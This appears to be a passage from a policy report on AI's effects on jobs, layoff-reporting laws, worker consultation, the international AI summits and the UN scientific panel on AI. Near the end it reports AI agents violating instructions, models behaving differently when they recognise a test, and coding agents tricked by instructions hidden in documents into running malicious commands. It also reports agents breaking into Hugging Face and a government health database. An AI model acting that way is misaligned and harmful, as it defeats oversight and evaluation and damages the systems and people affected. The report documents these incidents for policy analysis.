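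The figures also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a similar count, recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May and 1,265 in October. Cuts rose again in November, and the total for 2026 reached 142,393, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). AI capabilities did not fall that sharply between May and October, so the count probably reflects when large companies announce cuts more than what AI can do.

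Official statistics cover far more people but contain little about AI. In *AI and the American Workforce*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mercatus Center labour economist Palagashvili (2026) explained that federal household surveys record a person's occupation but not how AI is changing the work. Business surveys include questions about AI, but statistical agencies do not routinely link the answers to hiring or pay. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. When the Census Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function" instead of only in producing goods or services, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17%.

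These sources do not yet show broad job losses. About 95% of the companies that use AI reported no change in total employment. Some 44% used it to help workers with their tasks, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones. The most worrying sign is that fewer people aged 22 to 25 are getting jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. But hiring in many of those occupations began to fall before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not be the main cause. In August, Goldman found visible effects, but only in "a narrow set of industries and workers". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October a Goldman memo described the effects spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

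Part of the evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses and whose records do not show whether someone who failed to get a job became self-employed instead. Palagashvili found that applications to start businesses that showed no sign of hiring soon rose by 26.8% in AI-exposed sectors between early 2024 and early 2026, while they fell by 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. These figures do not establish that AI was the cause, and they do not show whether the new business owners had wanted to leave employment or had run out of alternatives.

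Developers also have evidence from records of how people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts samples of conversations with the company's model, Claude, by job task and by whether the user hands over the whole task or works through it with Claude's help. It can detect a change in how people use AI before any employer announces a layoff. But it covers only one company's products, and a conversation doesn't show whether the user later lost a job. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists combined usage data with official statistics and found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but tentative evidence of weaker hiring of young people.

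| Source | What it measures | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff announcements | Cuts that companies blame on AI | Hiring freezes, unfilled posts, other causes | Employers, who choose what reason to give |
| Household surveys | Employment and occupation | Changes to tasks within a job | Government statisticians |
| Business surveys | Whether companies use AI and what they say it changed | Which workers gained or lost | Government statisticians |
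| Payroll records | Hiring and pay at the companies covered | Self-employment | Payroll companies |
| Developers' usage data | Tasks for which people use a particular AI system | Rival systems, effects on the user's job | The developer |

Developers know which tasks people give to AI, and employers know which jobs they cut, but nobody has both sets of information. Palagashvili suggests that Congress order a secure link between companies' survey answers on AI and federal employment records, so economists could compare companies that use AI with those that do not. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill before the Senate, would add questions on AI to several surveys. It would also give developers a way to share usage data with statisticians, but sharing would be voluntary, so developers could withhold unwelcome figures.

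### Making employers report

American states have begun to use layoff notices to collect this information. Laws known as WARN Acts require large employers to notify workers and the authorities some weeks before a mass layoff. Several newer proposals would create reports separate from these notices.

| Measure | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | Whether automation contributed to the layoffs | In use since March 2025 |
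| Connecticut's AI law | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technology | In effect since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Whether AI or other automation caused the layoffs | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, every year | Passed by legislators, unsigned in early September 2026 |
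| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Before Congress |
| Workforce Transparency Act | How workers use AI, if the employer volunteers it | Before Congress |

New York's layoff notice is the only one with a substantial record. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and then name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none named AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but employers elsewhere in the country were publicly blaming it for tens of thousands of cuts. Goldman Sachs, which has its headquarters in New York, also linked planned layoffs to AI in that period, according to OECD's *Goldman Sachs Plans Layoffs Citing AI-Driven Efficiency* (2025). The bank's cuts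 may have been too small or too scattered to require a notice. Still, the contrast suggests that companies give different reasons to investors and to the state. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the checkbox would be only a formality without clear guidance on what counts.

California will publish a summary of these layoffs every quarter, which should make the information more useful to people outside the company. But SB 951 doesn't change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the size of layoff that triggers a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An employer that cuts 40 jobs generally doesn't have to file a notice. Sixty days is enough time to apply for jobs but not to train for a new occupation.

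New York's second, broader measure would cover listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, and would count jobs they leave unfilled because of AI as well as layoffs, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Unions including the Teamsters support it. Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it by 4 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

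The US House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would do much the same nationally. Listed companies and federal agencies would report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the Labor Department would publish the results and the data behind them within 60 days. Regulators would decide which private companies to include. The House text sets no specific penalty for companies that fail to report.

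Both proposals depend on employers judging what AI caused. The research organisation GovAI reviewed six federal bills in *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* and doubted that anyone can do this reliably. Suppose a company has 100 customer-service staff and finds that 80 could do the work with an AI assistant. It keeps all 100 until sales fall, then lays off 30. Under the House bill, the company would report how many layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, and it could honestly answer none, 20 or 30. Answers to plainer questions, such as how many people did the job before and after the company introduced AI, would be easier to check.

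The Workforce Transparency Act avoids the problem by collecting no information on the cause of layoffs. Several leading AI companies have endorsed it, according to The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*. Voluntary data could show how office workers use AI, but an employer replacing its staff would have little reason to take part. A separate House draft has provisions on layoffs and on monitoring AI's effect on jobs. It would also override state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, and so could put some of the state measures at risk.

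### A say before the decision

Reports on layoffs reach the government after an employer has decided on them. Works councils, the elected staff bodies common in Germany and several other European countries, can get involved earlier. A German employer must tell its works council about plans to use AI early enough for the two to discuss them. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system, and the employer pays for the expert. This gives councils some of the technical help that many governments lack.

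A German works council has uneven powers. It can hold up a system that can monitor staff until it and the employer agree or an arbitration panel decides. But in January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let its employees use ChatGPT without the council's consent. The employees used private accounts that the employer could not see, so the council's right to a say over monitoring did not apply. If AI leads to large job cuts, the council cannot forbid them, but it can insist on compensation for those who leave.

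American workers have fewer rights to consultation and depend more on bargaining power. Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios must tell writers if any material they hand over came from AI, and must meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they plan to use the technology. The affected workers clearly changed a decision in this case, but workers in few other occupations could stop an industry for five months.

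Developers have also approached unions directly. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, agreed to share information about where AI was heading and to bring workers' views into its development. The partnership informs unions earlier than a layoff notice would, but gives them no power to delay a product. Governments have set up advisory bodies. New York Governor Kathy Hochul's commission on the future of work met in autumn 2026 to prepare recommendations on AI (Browne, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*). She does not have to adopt them.

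### Complaints and public panels

People outside a workplace can complain if they know AI was involved. The EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. The Act does not entitle the person to compensation. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate right to complain to the EU AI Office about the model's developer.

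Public incident databases accept more kinds of harm than incident-reporting laws do. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports and uses AI to help classify them, lists the planned job losses at Goldman Sachs as a harm, which most of those laws would not. But the monitor depends on journalists finding the story, and companies are not obliged to respond to an entry. The volunteer-supported AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, but companies don't have to respond to those either.

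A few organisations have asked the public for advice before anything went wrong. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. It showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well at language and mathematics. The following year Anthropic chose one principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the rules for its Claude 3 models, so the public had a small influence on a real product.

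Citizens' assemblies give people more time and access to experts. The best-documented example of what happens to their advice is the French climate assembly of 2019 and 2020, in which 150 randomly chosen citizens drew up 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass nearly all of them on "without filter". In 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The assembly had wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law that followed banned them only where the train took under two and a half.

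Both exercises therefore support critics who say that governments consult for show, although each did change something. The screenwriters could penalize the other side for ignoring them, which the citizens' panels had no way to do. Without that leverage, a panel's influence depends on what its sponsor commits to in advance, such as answering each recommendation by a set date and giving reasons for any it rejects. The French case suggests that a promise to accept nearly everything is less useful, because a government that breaks it can still choose which recommendations to keep.

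### Seats for countries without developers

Many governments have no regular place in international discussions of AI. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions. The figure comes from a 2024 UN report on membership of seven initiatives outside the UN, so it is weak evidence about participation in the newer UN Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so many might struggle to say what they wanted even if they took part.

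The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. This protects them from instructions, but it also means a member from Kenya does not speak for the Kenyan government, let alone for Kenyan call-centre staff. Regional balance is also an imperfect guide to local experience. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, by the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, highlights the Nigerian computer scientist Rita Orji, who works at a university in Canada. She may know Nigeria's problems very well, but she does not experience the effects of decisions about its labour market as a worker there would.

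Under rules dating from 1919, each member state of the International Labour Organization (ILO) sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. Each delegate votes independently, so a union delegate can oppose her own government. No comparable body exists for frontier AI. A similar body for AI would include people who see its effects early, though unions represent only part of the workforce, and usually a small part in poorer countries.

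### Jobs lost in one country, profits taxed in another

Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers could lose jobs to AI and be unable to pay for the consequences. The United States can tax its developers and spend the money on people who lose work. Other governments cannot tax those developers as easily, and companies in their countries may be slow to adopt AI and benefit from it. The countries in most danger have many office jobs that a foreign customer could move or automate. They could lose tax revenue from those wages just as more people need support.

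Suppose that a call centre employs 1,000 people at $20,000 a year, and the government collects 30% of their wages, or $6 million. An American developer's AI system can do the same work for $5 million, which saves $15 million. What the government loses depends on who keeps that saving:

- **A domestic company keeps it.** If the government taxes the extra profit at 25%, it collects $3.75 million and is $2.25 million worse off, before it pays any unemployment benefits.
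- **A foreign customer keeps it.** If the call centre worked for a bank abroad, and the bank now buys the AI system itself, the government loses the whole $6 million.

In both cases the loss shrinks as people find other work. The argument is therefore strongest for countries that export office services, such as India, where information technology and outsourcing employ more than five million people. It is weaker for countries whose own companies would keep most of the savings.

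Governments could tax the sale of AI services instead, but businesses can usually reclaim value-added tax on what they buy. A tax on foreign technology companies' revenue would reach the developer more directly, but it risks retaliation. Canada dropped such a tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Leicht's premise about taxation is therefore fairly sound, although large job losses of this kind are still a forecast.

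Forecasts are especially valuable to these countries because of when layoffs from AI may come. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman now expects AI to displace about that share of workers, and finds that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns. If that pattern holds, steady employment during an expansion is weak evidence that jobs are safe. A finance ministry that waited for the layoffs to appear would have to respond in a recession, when its revenue was already falling.

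The developers who know most about coming systems lack credibility because they have something to sell. Leicht reports that visits from the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers, who suspect hype, more sceptical. He wants American foreign-policy and security officials, as well as British officials, to tell allies what they know. Allies might trust these officials more than a company, but the American government also promotes American AI abroad, so its forecasts would raise some of the same suspicion.

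Sharing data would help more than sharing conclusions. Local economists could make their own forecasts, and disagree with the American ones, if they had usage figures for their own country and evaluation results by type of task. An international body could do this work for countries that lack the staff. The ILO estimated in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but exposure measures where AI could change tasks, not how many jobs will be lost or when.

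### Could early warnings do harm?

People may act on a warning that turns out to be wrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would have waited even longer for scans. Current forecasts are also far from the data. At a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month, the United States would take more than a century to lose one job in 11. This net figure understates displacement, because it subtracts new jobs from those lost.

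GovAI also warns that a government that prepares too little could leave people without help to find new work. The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond. Collecting better data or designing a retraining scheme does little harm if the layoffs never come, while closing a medical course is hard to undo. GovAI therefore favours support that can grow or shrink with AI's measured effects. For example, a government could decide in advance to open extra training places in a region once job losses there passed a set level. It would need reliable local figures to know when that had happened.

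## What have the AI summits achieved?

The AI summits helped governments set up AI institutes and pushed companies to publish safety policies, but nearly all of this came from the first two meetings. Far more people attended the later summits, but they were asked to do less. Supporters credit the summits with building understanding inside governments and creating lasting institutions, while critics think leaders mainly use them to display agreement.

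### Four summits and their results

| Summit | Who came | Who signed | Main promises | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 people, 28 countries | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI, a shared scientific report | UK and US institutes, the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A smaller meeting, partly online | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | Shared risk thresholds, company safety frameworks | At least 12 frameworks, a network of institutes, no shared thresholds |
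| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 people | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Delegates from over 100 countries, several hundred thousand visitors | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Wider use of AI, company data on how people use it | Investment pledges of over $250 billion |

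The Bletchley Declaration required very little, and the practical results came from decisions made alongside it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that several developers agreed to let the new UK institute test their models before release, and that governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence.

In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds.

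The United States and the UK refused to sign that statement. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It denied that it was following the United States.

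A year later the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China and the rest of the G7. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation, although the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The text was also easy to sign because, according to the think tank CEPA, it never uses the words "risk" or "safety".

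*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, found that the summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI, although OpenAI's Sam Altman told the summit that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away. Developers promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are milder than those made in Seoul, but the findings could give labour statisticians some of the usage data they lack.

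### Does preparing for a summit build expertise?

Hosting a summit could force a government to learn about AI, because it has to brief its ministers, draft a declaration and decide what its guests should discuss. The UK is the best example, although it announced its £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, about six weeks before it announced the summit. The taskforce hired researchers over the summer, and officials published a paper on the risks of frontier AI a week before the summit. The government then turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

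The idea of building expertise in the UK therefore did not come from the summit, but the summit set a deadline and held the prime minister's attention, which probably made it easier to recruit researchers and get access to models. The institute has also outlasted the government that founded it. Labour kept funding it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The other three hosts also announced institutes within about a year of their summits, though none has built one on the scale of Britain's. South Korea's opened six months after the Seoul summit, while France announced one ten days before the Paris summit and India a year before New Delhi. But Japan, Singapore and Canada set up institutes without hosting a summit, so joining the group of governments that formed after Bletchley may have mattered more than hosting. Kerry and colleagues trace the international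 network of institutes to Bletchley.

Expertise may also help summits succeed. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue that the early meetings benefited from hosts who already knew a lot about AI safety, and warn that future hosts may know less. They also credit the summits with making some governments take AI more seriously. They are not neutral observers, because one lead author, Henry de Zoete, had advised the British prime minister on AI, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo.

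There is less evidence that guests learn much from the summits. The low awareness that Wilkinson and colleagues found among diplomats persisted a month after the New Delhi summit. This is not surprising, because a minister who attends a summit for two days learns less than officials who spend months preparing for one.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the easiest summit result to measure, because companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They promised to assess severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below those thresholds.

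METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the companies have published. This was the position in December 2025:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Framework published since | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

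Three of the 20 companies already had frameworks, so the commitments could have prompted at most the nine that the other 17 companies announced later. The deadline seems to have mattered. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, and several appeared in the days before the Paris summit. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

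None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine developers, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none by June 2026 and that France's Mistral had none either. But Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have to show regulators a framework that the public cannot see. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two leading Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

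The published frameworks are weakest on the companies' main promise. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

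The promise to stop has also weakened. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had softened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some would now pause only if competitors did. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but it bases this finding on the companies' own documents. The companies have a reasonable defence, because a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But if each company waits for the others to pause, the pledges restrain none of them unless they can check on one another.

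The commitments have probably had more influence through law. Velasco and colleagues say the EU's Code of Practice built on them, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish broadly similar frameworks. California might have passed such a law anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul. Bengio said in 2024 that governments would need to back the companies' promises with regulation. The Future of Life Institute found that developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

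The summits have therefore done more than display agreement. About half the companies that had work to do to meet their Seoul commitments did it, and governments then had a model for rules they could enforce. The criticism that summits only display agreement applies better to the governments' own promise of shared thresholds, which has had no comparable result.

### What a wider agenda gained and lost

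France deliberately moved away from the safety focus of the first two summits, according to the non-profit Partnership on AI, which sat on the Paris steering committee. France chose five themes: public interest, work, innovation, trust and security, and global governance. India went further and opened its summit to the public. Brookings put attendance in New Delhi at 300,000 and called the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 600,000.

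The wider agenda gave more governments a reason to come. Many countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but they have farms, clinics and schools that could use AI. India was also the first host from the Global South, and could speak for governments that worried more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

Attendance at the summits grew, but not every group gained influence. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found that civil society and academics still had a limited role after four summits. According to Alanoca and Okolo, organisers of the New Delhi summit left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day technology executives attended. The summit's dates also clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan.

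As their agenda broadened, the summits lost focus on the systems that had prompted the first one. Velasco and colleagues had warned before Paris that a broad agenda would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into unrelated disputes, such as how to regulate social media. A text that 90 parties can sign also has to be acceptable to the least willing of them. In New Delhi, the parties included the US government, which opposed global rules, and many countries that mainly wanted access to AI.

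The change of government in Washington probably contributed too. A 2025 summit focused narrowly on safety would have faced the same American objections. But France had chosen its themes before Trump took office, so his administration cannot fully explain the shift.

### Rival meetings in the summer of 2026

Governments also discussed AI at other meetings in June and July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes these meetings and summarises a discussion among policy specialists on 23 July. The specialists gave informed opinions but spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell who held which view.

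The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was the only one of these meetings open to all 193 UN members. Participants sent over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. When the organisers asked about priorities, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Many governments evidently feel they lack capacity, although at the UN the term covers computing power and training to use AI as well as the ability to assess it.

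The Dialogue produced no binding commitments. It ended with calls for an inclusive system of governance, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported. Some of the specialists Tanner and colleagues heard from saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the debate, while others found it abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and growth.

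*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that including every country on formally equal terms gives the forum's results legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything specific. It suggests building on subjects where views already converge, and identifies child protection as the clearest example in the co-chairs' summary. The forum's second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is meant to produce common understandings on priorities.

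A critic writing for Tech Policy Press proposed a stricter test, which would require the Dialogue to have a short list of projects, named people in charge of them and regular progress reports. The Dialogue has new co-chairs and a date for its next session, but the General Assembly has so far authorised no meetings beyond that one.

AI for Good, which the UN's telecommunications agency held in Geneva from 7 to 10 July, was more practical. A Chinese government research academy used the summit to invite organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating AI models. A new commission of about 44 members met there for the first time. It brings heads of state from countries such as Rwanda and Estonia together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, and its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Leaders of small states rarely get such access to these companies,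 but the companies also have products to sell them.

At its World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, China presented itself as a partner that would help other countries build their own AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Three weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a Washington summit on supply chains, part of the American initiative Pax Silica. Some of the specialists feared that the two projects together would divide governments into camps.

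The divide is mostly over who organises cooperation and on what terms. Both powers had signed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier, and both were offering technology to other countries. Tanner and colleagues also report that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American models after Washington suspended Fable 5. These governments may join a forum to secure supplies, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of how far they agree on AI's dangers.

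### AI at the General Assembly

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), also from the Center on International Cooperation. This shows how much attention AI now gets, but leaders can mention AI without understanding it.

The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, on 23 September. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI was making dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the invited experts' proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted common standards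 for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Several of these requests resemble work that governments had promised at Seoul or begun in their network of institutes. Kratsios, replying for the United States, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position.

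Recent incidents may have done more than any summit to put the subject before the Council. One was the Hugging Face break-in. Australia's prime minister disclosed another on the day of the meeting, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The specialists at the July discussion had expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. The two countries did agree on an incident channel that week, but at the White House rather than through the UN.

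### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN Dialogue meets in New York. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity and safe, responsible use, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping the programme. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the meeting and host the next one in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026).

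The summits have helped to create institutions, but the series is not itself an institution. In an update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) point out that each host sets its own agenda and that the secretariat is still improvised. A new host can therefore drop a promise without anyone having to explain why, as happened to the Seoul thresholds. The Partnership on AI has offered to track whether governments and companies keep their summit commitments, but it cannot make them account for commitments they break.

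Velasco and colleagues want the summits to have a small permanent staff and two separate tracks. Countries with advanced AI capabilities or relevant expertise would discuss frontier AI with the leading developers, while a larger group would discuss how to use AI for the public good. This could restore the focus of Bletchley without excluding any country from the summits. But it would leave most countries out of the discussion of dangers that could affect them, and many came to Paris and New Delhi because they no longer wanted others to decide for them. Regular reports from the first track to the second would help, provided that the governments receiving them had someone who could evaluate them.

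## What can scientific advisory bodies contribute?

A scientific advisory body can give every government the same account of what researchers know about AI. But it cannot test systems that developers do not share, or decide what a country's goals should be. Two such bodies now assess AI for governments worldwide: the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

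### How the two bodies work

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The team then issued shorter updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November. The second edition, published in February 2026, involved more than 100 experts and concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. It reports, for example, that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

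The UN General Assembly created its Panel by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel reviews existing research on non-military AI. It must produce one report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. Secretary-General António Guterres nominated 40 people from over 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

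The members first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they held over 60 online meetings and spent three days together in Madrid. Bengio explained the process to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record. No member could veto the majority view, but any member could have a disagreement noted in the report, and none did. The next report will inform the Global Dialogue's second session in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded.

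The table compares both bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
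| Choice of authors | The chair's writing team, with advisers nominated by governments | 40 members recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the General Assembly | Scientists nominated by governments and observer organisations, selected by the IPCC's elected leadership |
| Government review | Advisers comment but have no veto | None | Governments comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |
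| Speed | Full editions about a year apart, with shorter updates | One report a year, with briefs | A full set of reports every five to eight years |
| Access to developers' data | No right to unpublished data | No right to unpublished data | Not applicable |

Climate researchers get much of their data from weather stations and satellites that governments run. Companies hold the equivalent data on AI, and neither AI body can make them hand it over. A proposal from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommended an industry advisory council that would tell the Panel about new risks and trends. The Panel would learn about these sooner, but companies would still choose what to reveal. The proposal also recommended a cap of three experts with industry ties per working group.

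Many governments worry about Panel members' outside ties. At the June briefing, the EU's representative asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest, since many members have links to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. One member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud (Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released*, 2026). Members must disclose such interests, but the founding resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

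### What the UN Panel found

The United Nations (2026) summarised the Panel's warning in its press release as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the reasons. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and AI agents already violate instructions in some cases. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so good test results are less reliable than they seem. Attackers who hid instructions in documents got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English.

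Much of the Panel's evidence on loss of control came from laboratories, and 84% is the highest rate it found, not an average. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month the report came out, which suggests that the Panel was not exaggerating.

The Panel concluded that "most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise" to assess frontier models. It found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel's evidence on staffing is thin. It cites only one article for its statement that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up, and that article dates from 2024, when most AI institutes were new or did not yet exist. The later 24-country assessment by Qiao and colleagues is better evidence, and it also found that technical evaluation was a weak point.

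The Panel also repeats the warning in Bengio's other report about an evidence dilemma: "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Bengio told the General Assembly that studies take months or years to complete and publish, while developers release systems without waiting for the results. He suggested that governments accept this gap and let the size of the possible harm guide them, as risk managers do.

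The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this argument, so the two are not independent findings. The Panel adds the agreement of its members, who include Chinese, Russian and American scientists and who endorsed the report as a broad consensus. They also called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and described ways to get evidence sooner, such as harder tests, methods for examining a model's inner workings and monitoring after release.

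### When do assessments change policy?

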